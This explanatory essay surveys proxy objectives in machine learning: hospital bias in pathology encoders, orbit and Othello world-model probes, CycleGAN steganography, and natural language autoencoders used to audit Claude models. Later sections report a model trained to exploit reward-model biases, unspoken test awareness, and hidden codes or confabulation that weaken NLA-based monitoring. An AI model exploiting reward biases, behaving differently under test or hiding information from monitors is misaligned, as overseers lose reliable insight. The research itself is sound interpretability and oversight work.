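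Training did not require these encoders to ignore the hospital. A general-purpose encoder should arguably record every real difference between images, and whoever builds a classifier on top can discard what the task does not need. De Jong and colleagues consider this objection but doubt that the hospital signature can be separated cleanly. Hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the hospital correlates with disease, and the parts of a vector that encode the two probably overlap.

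The objection is right about the training loss, which does not distinguish between a scanner and a tumour. The harm the signature does depends on the data for the later task. Lin and colleagues tested three arrangements of that data. In the first, every hospital contributed cases of every class to both training and testing. In the second, the test slides came from new hospitals. In the third, each hospital supplied only one class for training and a different one for testing, so a classifier that used the hospital to predict the class would be wrong. The table shows the results for UNI.

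| Task | Same hospitals, mixed classes | New hospitals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 94.8% | 93.3% | 79.6% |
| Kidney cancer type | 94.8% | 86.7% | 69.2% |
| Sarcoma type | 95.9% | 87.5% | 22.4% |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 68.8% | 50.1% | 29.2% |
| IDH1 mutation in brain cancer | 91.8% | 75.9% | 29.2% |

The reversed test used slightly fewer slides, but when classes were mixed, UNI's accuracy on those slides was within two points of its accuracy in the first column. When every hospital supplies every class, the hospital signature doesn't predict the class and does little harm. On sarcomas in the reversed test, the classifier scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had mostly learned the hospital. The TP53 result is perhaps more worrying, because the mutation is hard to see in a slide and moving to new hospitals was enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

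Lin and colleagues consider the move to new hospitals the most common case in practice. The reversed test is artificial, but something close to it could arise with rare diseases, when no single hospital has enough cases of every kind. Grisi and colleagues tested intermediate cases by gradually strengthening the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Encoders that placed tiles with the same diagnosis from different hospitals closer together lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three collections.

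Searching for similar cases is riskier than classification because it relies directly on distances between embeddings, with no later training step to reduce the influence of the hospital signature. When the query and the archive came from different hospitals, the share of UNI's top matches with the right diagnosis fell from 74.1% to 56.9%.

Differences in stain and scanner are not always so damaging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) tested seven models on sarcomas and similar tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several were robust to these changes, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

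### Correcting the image or the vector

Stain normalisation is the oldest remedy, and its results are inconsistent. When Lin and colleagues tested it on kidney tiles from new hospitals, it raised accuracy with Virchow from 78.1% to 87.9% but slightly lowered accuracy with UNI. In the reversed test, it raised accuracy with Prov-GigaPath from 52.1% to 63.9% and lowered accuracy with UNI from 72.2% to 58.9%.

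Batch correction adjusts the finished vectors so that those from different hospitals have similar statistics. In Kömen and colleagues' tests, applying such corrections after training reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. Correction can also remove useful information if, for example, one hospital supplies mostly tumour samples. That hospital's average vector then contains features of tumours, and subtracting it weakens the signal the classifier uses.

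A third approach is distillation, in which a small encoder learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, used it to produce H0-mini from H-optimus-0. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found that the two had almost equal average robustness indices, 0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for H-optimus-0. H0-mini did better on whole-slide tasks (56.7 against 54.4 points) but worse at predicting gene activity (a correlation of 0.396 against 0.415). On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found a clearer gain in robustness, from 0.66 to 0.74.

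### Fine-tuning the encoder

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's vectors for Camelyon tiles clustered by scanning hospital, not by whether the tile contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered by the presence of cancer instead, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data. The average score on whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

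The preprint reports no trade-off between robustness and performance, but this holds only for combined rankings. In tile classification with a linear probe, four of the ten encoders got worse, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, and the average hardly changed. One of the combined rankings also counts resistance to deliberately manipulated images, and that resistance improved for all ten encoders. The preprint does not describe the training method, so other researchers cannot check or repeat it.

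*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does describe its method, called SPECTRA. It uses a public collection in which researchers stained neighbouring sections of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners, giving 91 versions of 16,278 matched locations. Training has three steps:

1. Choose two versions, each with its own combination of stain and scanner, and 900 locations.
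2. For each tile in one version, find the tile from the same location among all 900 in the other, with InfoNCE as the loss.
3. Update a small set of added weights, less than 5% of the encoder's size, and leave the original weights alone.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder cannot identify the match from that signature and has to use the tissue.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37. These gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because the index also determined when to stop training. But average results for gene activity and slide classification also improved for all seven, usually slightly. The predicted probabilities became less reliable for four encoders. On one set of TCGA tiles, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points.

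That drop could mean that the encoders lost useful biological detail, or that they lost a shortcut, since hospital and cancer type are closely linked in TCGA. A PathoROB test also uses TCGA tiles but balances two cancer types across two hospitals, so the hospital does not help predict the cancer type. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on this test changed by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. A lost shortcut would explain why the two tests gave different results, although they also differ in their cancer types and classifiers.

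## A planet-orbit predictor without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly, but they found little sign of Newton's law of gravitation when they adapted the model to new tasks. Every position in the orbits follows from that law, and the data contain no distraction like the stain and scanner traces on tissue slides.

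The proxy objective is to predict the next position, and the intended target is what Vafa and colleagues call the *world model*. Here the term means the states of the system that generated the data, such as the masses, positions and velocities of the planets, rather than a network used by a planner.

### Ten million solar systems

Each simulated system had one star and between one and ten planets. The star's mass varied tenfold, and the planets differed in mass, distance from the star and orbital shape. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

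The researchers wrote each system out as a sequence of positions, one week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the rest. Each coordinate could range over 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They divided this range into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, much as a language model treats a word. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in 10 million sequences.

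The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position on systems outside its training data. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than the error from repeating the last position. It could also generate long orbits accurately from its own predictions.

### Forecasting without a force

Some arithmetic shows why such accuracy doesn't require the law. Suppose the Earth moves around the Sun in a circle at constant speed, covering 2.57 million km per day. A forecaster who knows only today's position $r_t$ and yesterday's $r_{t-1}$ can assume that the Earth will repeat yesterday's step:

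$$\hat r_{t+1} = 2r_t - r_{t-1}$$

A forecast from the last two daily positions continues the Earth in a straight line and misses by about 44,000 km, or 1.7% of the distance travelled, because the Sun's gravity bends the path. Newton's law would correct the miss, but a third past position supplies most of the correction, because it shows how much the path bent the day before, and the path bends by almost the same amount each day. The resulting forecast, $3r_t - 3r_{t-1} + r_{t-2}$, misses by about 760 km.

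The table extends this to a fourth position, and to positions one week apart.

| Past positions used | Miss, daily steps | Miss, weekly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,570,000 km | 18,000,000 km |
| 2 | 44,000 km | 2,200,000 km |
| 3 | 760 km | 260,000 km |
| 4 | 13 km | 31,000 km |

These formulas measure how the path bends and have no terms for mass or force. Newton's law instead predicts the bending from the star's mass and the planet's distance.

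The bins in the training data are 2.1 million km wide, so the straight-line forecast for the Earth's weekly steps is off by only about one bin. Rounding positions to bins would make the longer formulas less accurate than they are in the table, but a model can reduce the rounding error by using many more past positions. With six-month steps, the Earth travels halfway around the Sun each time, and the formulas fail. But a planet pulled only by its star repeats the same ellipse, so a model that infers the ellipse and the period can still calculate any later position. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits in a similar way, by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time without calculating a force.

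### Five laws of gravity

To find out whether the model could use Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The first test used the eight planets of our solar system. The model received the true force for 1% of the observations and had to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor in both size and direction. Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of mass. The answer therefore depended only on the planet's position relative to the Sun, which was in the input. An "oracle" that received the true state and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points predicted the forces well from equally few labels.

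The second test covered 10,000 solar systems and only the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues applied *symbolic regression* to the model's predictions, which means that a program searched for a short formula to fit them. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

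Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The second test was harder for the model than for the oracle. A planet's path around a much heavier star doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so the model couldn't work out the mass from the orbit, while the oracle received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so two known forces are enough to determine the effect of the masses.

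They conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. If no short formula fits the predictions well, symbolic regression may return a different one for each sample even if the model does the same thing throughout. The results are stronger evidence that the model doesn't use Newton's law than that it uses five other laws.

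Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. Their training texts do contain Newton's law, so in this case the difficulty was recognising where it applied.

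### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one function of the state. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues looked at the model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data permit several. Their *inductive bias probe* has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, meaning a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to a state.
2. Create many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.
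3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each set.
4. Have all the copies predict outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs, some in the same state and some in different states.

The simplest case is a *lattice*, a row of up to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". If the frog starts on the first pad, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second. To create a data set, a program randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each pad and labels every sequence with the 0 or 1 on its final pad. A model that tracks the frog's position should give these two sequences the same label in all 100 copies. If two sequences end on different pads, their labels should match by chance in about half the copies.

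Two scores capture this. With $\hat m_D(x)$ for the prediction on input $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the state of $x$, they are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is low if the model treats inputs with the same state differently, and D-IB is low if it treats inputs with different states as the same. A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

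Because the states of a solar system are continuous, the researchers measured how well the copies' predictions for one orbit input could be used to predict those for another. They compared the results with those of an oracle that received the true state. The orbit model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. It also did badly in an easier version with two bodies of similar mass and two labelled points from every orbit. The formula fitted to its force predictions in that version was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is wrong but does decrease with distance.

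### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white tiles on an 8 by 8 board, and a move can change the colour of tiles already there. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on the moves of 20 million games and never gave them the board. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

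The table shows the probe's scores for these networks and for untrained networks given the same fine-tuning. The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent networks, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a memory from one item to the next.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
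| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on games made four of the five networks more consistent for sequences that lead to the same board, but it made all five more likely to treat different boards alike.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since they were trained to predict these. They therefore split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often got tiles wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

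The lattice gave similar results. All the networks made only legal moves, and their probe scores were high with few positions but fell as the number of positions grew. With five positions, the LSTM scored 0.782 for R-IB and 0.921 for D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677. The three middle positions allow the same moves, and the networks were more likely to merge these than positions with different legal moves.

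The transformer's ability to look back at every earlier move may partly explain its low scores. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that next-token training therefore doesn't encourage it to compress the past into a single state, and they add a latent-prediction loss that does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent networks also grouped boards by legal moves, and they cannot revisit earlier moves. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, so a recurrent network must keep more information than the current legal moves to play legally for a whole game, even if it makes little use of that information in the probe.

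### Knowledge that fine-tuning does not use

Kenneth Li and colleagues, and later Neel Nanda and colleagues, had earlier found evidence that networks trained on Othello moves represent the board, by training probes to read it from the networks' activations. Vafa and colleagues object that a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the state from a network without showing which one the network uses. They add that Nanda and colleagues' results depended on whether the tiles were described by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

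Some of Vafa and colleagues' own results suggest that the networks do represent much of the board. They fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions that depend on the board, such as which player has more tiles. Training on games had raised the transformer's accuracy on the tile question from 75.4% to 95.6%, and accuracy also rose on the other two. A network that represented only the legal moves probably could not count tiles so well. Vafa and colleagues stress that networks with better probe scores did better on these questions, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and involved only five networks.

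The probe's scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples in each data set instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its R-IB fell from 0.703 to 0.578. The scores therefore measure the network and the fine-tuning procedure together. One objection is that a network might represent the state well, but fine-tuning might fail to use it.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gives an example of such a failure. He trained a transformer to answer seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The transformer never saw the cities' coordinates, but a linear probe could read them from its activations. Park then fine-tuned the model to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the model could also use the new cities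 in other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. A probe's errors in locating the new cities were almost ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances. A model that had the new cities in its training data from the start represented them as well as any others, so they were not inherently difficult to learn.

Park's experiment added new places, while the inductive bias probe teaches new functions of familiar states, so the two are not directly comparable. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) also reports evidence that fine-tuning does draw on a model's representation of the state. With the same fine-tuning on a cube puzzle, models tended to reach higher final accuracy when a probe could read the cube's state more accurately before fine-tuning.

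The strength of the objection depends on what the low score is taken to show. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a data set and returns a prediction rule. Under this definition, a low score is direct evidence of a fault, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model. It is weaker evidence that the network does not represent the state at all.

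### Ellipses from long histories, forces from short ones

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the orbit model's design, starting with its division of space into bins. At the start of training, the token vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins, so the network must learn from data where each bin lies. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on the token vectors explained only about 86% of the variance in the bins' true coordinates. Within each quarter of a circular orbit, the order of the points was badly scrambled. The network needs distances to calculate a force, and errors in position lead to errors in distance.

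Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this but found that bins worked better. With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulate when a network predicts from its own predictions, and simulated planets may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup of errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, networks using continuous coordinates beat those using bins at every training set size.

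These changes improved predictions but did not produce Newton's law. The number of past positions available to the network did make a difference. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity a linear probe could explain.

| Quantity | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

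Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a long history fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while a network with a short history calculates forces. The difference is one of degree, since both the ellipse and the force are fairly easy to read from either network, but the unexplained variance in the force is about a hundred times smaller with the shorter history.

The experiment's design makes this result almost inevitable. Liu and colleagues used the same star in every simulation, so two positions determine the next one, and the star's pull is the only correction to a straight-line forecast. A network that predicts well from two positions must therefore calculate something very close to the force. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass in their data, so a network would need at least a third position to infer it. Liu and colleagues say their constraints assume little about the law, but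 they chose two positions because Newton's equation of motion requires exactly two. They also did not run the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their force-based network would apply Newton's law to new tasks.

The networks with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which distorts an ellipse fitted to 100 points less than it distorts a force calculated from two. In this setting, the solution without Newton's law scores better on the proxy objective, so better optimisation would not have helped the networks learn the law.

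Commentators disagree about whether that solution counts as a failure. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that world models are not unique. People can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations, and several models may do equally well when the only task is to continue an orbit. The paper is more critical of the ellipse-fitting networks and compares their success to memorising the training distribution. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to Vafa and colleagues' use of "foundation model", since the term usually refers to large models with many uses.

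Liu suggests training on a wider range of physical systems. Fitting ellipses works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's laws apply to both. A network trained on both would be more likely to represent forces, but Liu and colleagues tested only single-planet orbits.

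## Round-trip training that hides codes and produces false explanations

The orbit model's outputs were only positions, so researchers needed further tests to find out what it had learned. Other methods train a network to translate its input into something people can read, such as a map or a paragraph of English. Without labels, designers cannot score the translation directly. They train a second network to translate it back, and penalise the difference between the original and the copy:

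$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(x,\, D(E(x))\big)$$

Here $E$ translates the input $x$ into a readable form, $D$ translates that form back, and $d$ measures the difference between the result and $x$. This is a reconstruction loss with a readable form in place of the compressed vector. A low loss shows that $D$ can decode the form, but not that the form is accurate.

Suppose two interpreters pass a story from English to French and back, and have agreed to swap the French words for "horse" and "ship". The English story comes back intact, but a French reader would picture a knight riding a ship. In general, if $\pi$ is any one-to-one swap of the possible intermediate forms, $E$ can apply it and $D$ can undo it:

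$$D\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(E(x)))\big) = D(E(x))$$

The loss is the same for every $\pi$. Designers usually add another requirement, for example that the map look like a real map or that the text stay close to ordinary English. This excludes gibberish, but a realistic map or a fluent sentence can still be false.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, learns from a set of photographs and a set of maps without being told which map belongs to which photograph. One network, $F$, turns aerial photographs into street maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Each has an opponent that learns to tell its pictures from real ones, which pushes the pictures to look realistic. The round-trip part of the loss, called cycle consistency, is

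$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \| G(F(x)) - x \|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \| F(G(y)) - y \|_1$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is a map and the double bars add up the differences between pixels. This term is meant to make $F$ draw the right place, since $G$ could not rebuild the photograph from an unrelated map.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that a CycleGAN trained on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 street maps could restore details that the maps did not visibly contain. $G$ could restore details such as a roof's skylights even when the map showed the roof as a plain patch of colour. Increasing the local contrast of the generated maps revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern. $F$ had hidden the missing details in this pattern, and $G$ had learned to decode them. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography.

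Chu and colleagues connect the pattern to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that greatly change a network's output. To show this, they took one map and searched for small changes that would make $G$ produce a photograph they had chosen. The altered maps looked the same as the original, but $G$ turned them into photographs of very different places.

An invisible pattern in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels can hold about 24 kilobytes, enough for a good compressed photograph of the same dimensions. The picture has 196,608 colour values, each on a scale of 256 steps, and changing a value by one step is invisible but can store one bit.

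Later researchers put random noise or a denoising step between the two passes. If the noise typically changes each value by four steps and the hidden pattern by only one, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits the pattern to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) \approx 0.044 \text{ bits per value}$$

or about one kilobyte in all. Noise therefore makes the hidden channel much smaller but does not close it. Denoising has a different drawback, because it can also remove fine detail that belongs on the map.

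*StegoGAN* (2024) lists two other remedies: replacing the round-trip term with a contrastive loss, and making the translation robust to small changes in its input. It criticizes these methods for assuming that every class of object in one kind of picture has a counterpart in the other. Maps, for example, have no symbol for a skylight, so as long as the loss penalizes failure to recover the skylight, training encourages $F$ to hide it.

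### Translating activations into English

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic applied round-trip training to a language model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers inside a network at one layer and position. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into English that people can read directly. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, instead split an activation into learned components that someone must then interpret.

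An NLA consists of two networks, both adapted from the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a short explanation. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. Both networks learn from pairs of these summaries and the matching activations, a stage called the warm start.
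2. For each new activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector. The closer this is to the original activation, the higher the explanation's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with high rewards, while the reconstructor trains to reduce its error.

A further penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as a measure of how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved since the warm start.

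Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

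The reconstruction loss does not require the explanation to be readable or to describe the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained went up. The warm start and the KL penalty therefore play the same role as CycleGAN's discriminators, which is to make the intermediate form look right.

### Evidence from audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian answer, the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they later found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired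 with answers in the original language.

The researchers tested whether explanations are connected with behaviour by editing one. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the edit fully succeeded only about half the time.

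NLAs may also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested when the model doesn't say so. The researchers checked explanations at 50 positions in each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one explanation that referred to a test, and on seven of these the model never said it suspected one. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, or two in 50. The rate for the tests fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

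Šekrst and Geld object that a state would change in the same way if it only registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The experiments are evidence of a difference between tests and ordinary use, but the description of it as a belief comes from the verbalizer.

In another experiment, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers. Its training texts included an invented Oxford study of these biases. With an NLA, the auditor could trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of the biases, even without access to the training data. The NLA also helped when the auditor could search the data from all stages of training. It did not help when the auditor could search only the texts from the first stage, because a simple search often found the invented study almost immediately.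 The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also indirectly learned about the study. Some of its mentions of the biases may therefore have come from its own weights instead of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor looking for clues, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the altered model represented when it produced the activation.

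### False details and hidden codes

NLA explanations contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors *confabulation*. They used a smaller Claude model to check each claim against the text and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims repeated at several neighbouring positions were also more reliable.

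Deleting individual true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, which suggests that training should reduce confabulation. Yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Deleting a false claim also did more harm when the claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. For example, a claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still lets the reconstructor infer that the text is about Korean history.

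The researchers also looked for a hidden code like CycleGAN's. If the verbalizer stored information in its choice or order of words, rewriting the explanation would destroy that information. Paraphrasing the explanation, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French caused only small drops in reconstruction quality, and these drops did not grow during training. Replacing it with a short summary caused larger drops, but the summary also left out ordinary content. The researchers found little evidence of a hidden code, though they think one would probably develop under enough optimisation.

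These tests can detect a code that depends on wording, but they can miss one that depends on false content. The two interpreters' swap would still work after a translation from French into German, because the German word would still mean "ship" and the second interpreter could still change it back to "horse". Similarly, a false but related detail still helps the reconstructor after someone paraphrases it.

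The verbalizer could also copy the original text, which would allow good reconstruction without explaining anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some copying, but the explanations are shorter than the texts, so the verbalizer cannot copy everything. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more copying when they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations shared runs of 11.2 tokens (words or parts of words) with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position NLA, so copying could account for much of that NLA's success.

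### Better reconstruction with more false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open language models. A separate language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text before the activation. Depending on the NLA, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. In one example from an NLA for the model Qwen, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three different names, all wrong.

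The explanations still contained useful information. A judge who saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models with Anthropic's method. As reconstruction improved, the explanations contained a larger share of unsupported claims and more writing defects. An index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. The explanations also became more informative. On questions with two possible answers, a judge without an explanation could only guess. With the explanation, its typical probability for the right answer was between 60% and 67% after the warm start and between 68% and 82% later in training.

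Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose, but Anthropic found a flat rate. The results may differ because of how each group judged the claims, or because Anthropic studied Claude while Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for much smaller open models.

A July 2026 study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Lek and colleagues cite, also found that the share of plausible claims fell in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Zhang and Turner then trained a second NLA, but asked Claude to write implausible summaries for its warm start. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the ordinary NLA's 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

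Nearly all of the implausible summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA, trained only on the part of each summary about the last word or phrase, reached 0.67. A few true words may therefore be enough for most of the reconstruction, even if the rest of the explanation is false.

In another test, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Training can evidently remove words that carry no information about the activation, but a false claim about a related subject does carry some, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. Zhang and Turner used a small language model and relatively little training data, and they note that their NLAs made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

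Better reconstruction can also make an NLA less useful for audits. Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom works at Anthropic, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tracked several measures of usefulness. All the measures improved sharply during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model had used to solve a maths problem.

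To reduce false explanations, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other measures. But the reward was also a proxy, and when they applied it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For example, an explanation might call a text an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is hard to get wrong but not very informative.

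### One changed word

A person using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for oversight needs to know which description of an activation is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes this from the easier task of recognising which activation a description belongs to. Training rewards only the easier task, because the loss compares each reconstruction with one activation and never compares two descriptions of the same activation.

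Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with its own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turned each competing description into a vector, and the winner was the description whose vector was closest to the true activation. This should give the NLA an advantage, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the test compares descriptions with the true activation, which a human monitor cannot do.

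The right explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions with a single altered claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval for that rate is 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The angles between the vectors show why one word makes so little difference. The reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If the direction is exactly perpendicular, the new error $\theta$ satisfies

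$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The falsehood adds only 0.06 degrees to the error, while using the explanation of a different activation adds almost 24.

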